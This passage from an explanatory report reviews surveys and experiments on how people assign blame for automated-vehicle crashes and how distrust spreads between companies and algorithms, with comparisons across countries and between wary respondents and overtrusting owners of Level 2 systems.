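The researchers describe the last study as a replication. The difference was statistically significant and in the same direction, but only a quarter as large as in study 4. The materials were much the same, so the smaller difference is probably due to who took part. A gap of 2.6 points in the most representative sample is a weak basis for predicting how the public will react to real crashes.

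In the second study, participants gave the machine 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone but 59.5 when a human supervised it. So having a human supervisor seems to reduce the blame placed on the maker.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with carmakers. The Miami jury in the Key Largo case assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver, as the experiments would suggest, but it also imposed heavy punitive damages on Tesla. Unlike participants in the experiments, who read only a short story about a crash, jurors hear weeks of evidence about the company's conduct.

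People may blame a driver supervising a partially automated car even when they know the job was too hard. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash but still held the driver primarily responsible. Human-factors research on complacency has evidently had little influence on how the public judges such crashes.

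The result changes when the comparison is between two separate cars. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* describes six crash scenarios, each with two versions that differed only in whether a person or a machine was driving. In five of them, people blamed the automated car more and trusted it less. In the other, the pattern reversed sharply, and a follow-up experiment linked this to how capable people thought the automated car was.

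These findings are compatible, because a machine that drives alone may get more blame than a person who drives alone, but less than a person who was supposed to be supervising it. A robotaxi company should therefore expect harsher judgements than the maker of a Level 2 system after a similar crash. That might help explain why, in a 2018 survey by the car-shopping site Autolist, consumers still trusted Tesla more than any other company with self-driving technology after the fatal crash in California. CleanTechnica, a site enthusiastic about electric cars, reported the result in *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech?* (2018). Tesla may still have lost trust after the crash, since it could have started further ahead.

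### Does one company's failure hurt the others?

Experiments outside driving suggest that when one algorithm makes a mistake, people expect other algorithms to fail too. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people on mistakes in government services, such as the allocation of benefits. Participants generalised less broadly from a human official's mistake, which they tended to blame on that official.

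Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same in four experiments and traced it largely to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) concerns immoral behaviour rather than errors. In its first experiment, with 720 people, a chatbot's bad conduct lowered opinions of all chatbots, and a human assistant's did the same for human assistants. Together, its two experiments suggested that people hold AI to a harsher standard.

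Car buyers reacted similarly to a scandal unrelated to automation. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019) used market data to show that Volkswagen's emissions scandal also damaged other German carmakers. Unlike the experiments, this study used evidence from real purchases, but buyers may have suspected the other companies of cheating too.

None of these studies measured whether the Cruise crash reduced trust in Waymo. AAA's question is about self-driving vehicles in general, so it cannot show this either. Distrust may spread less between well-known brands, because people judge them differently. In an experiment with 288 Americans described in The Conversation, Tesla's name reduced the perceived risk of a self-driving car four times as much as Ford's.

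How far people should generalise from one company's crash to other companies' cars depends on what failed. A software fault in Waymo's cars is only weak evidence about a competitor's cars, unless both companies rely on the same sensor, make the same assumption about human supervisors, or go unchecked because of the same gap in regulation.

### Outside the United States

Americans are not unusually nervous about driverless cars. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy. Pew found a similar share, 71%, in the United States, although the questions differed. Few Britons have had the chance to ride in a driverless taxi or watch one make a mistake, so their unease probably owes little to local crashes, though news from abroad could have shaped it.

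China would be a particularly useful comparison because the Xiaomi crash received intense attention there and the government responded within weeks. But there seems to be no public survey comparing Chinese drivers' answers to the same question before and after the crash. Sales are a poor substitute because the large share of new Chinese cars with Level 2 systems shows only that makers install them and buyers accept them. Many buyers may rarely switch them on.

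### Fearful public, overtrusting owners

The surveys cover different people from the field studies and crash investigations, which partly explains why the surveys can seem to contradict the evidence that drivers trusted their cars too much. In AAA's 2019 survey, people whose cars had driver assistance were 68% more likely to trust such features than other drivers, according to Insurance Journal. Owners choose their cars, and then relax over months of uneventful driving.

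A national survey would hardly detect excessive trust among these owners. Suppose 10% of drivers regularly use a Level 2 system and half of them trust it too much. That half would make up only 5% of the sample, which is smaller than the yearly noise in AAA's figures, even if they posed a serious safety problem on the road.

The questions also differ. AAA asks about riding in a car that drives itself, where the passenger gives up control. The owner of a Level 2 car keeps the steering wheel and pedals, and may feel in control while not using them. Even for fully self-driving vehicles, answers depend on the use. In AAA's *Automated Vehicle Survey* (2019), 71% of respondents were afraid to ride in one, but 53% were comfortable with a more limited use. The uses it asked about included short trips at low speed, food and package delivery, and carrying children or other loved ones.

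The same person can overestimate what the technology can do and still dislike the idea of depending on it. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of drivers expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision, but only 9% said they would trust a self-driving vehicle. If both figures describe the same sample, at least 13% of drivers believed such a system could drive by itself but were afraid or unsure about riding in a self-driving car.

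People who fear self-driving cars will not necessarily be cautious when they drive one. Someone who would never book a robotaxi may borrow a relative's car, find that it steers itself smoothly along the motorway, and look down at a phone. To detect that risk, researchers would have to survey drivers about what they expect their own car to do when a stopped truck appears ahead, then compare the answers with what the car can do.
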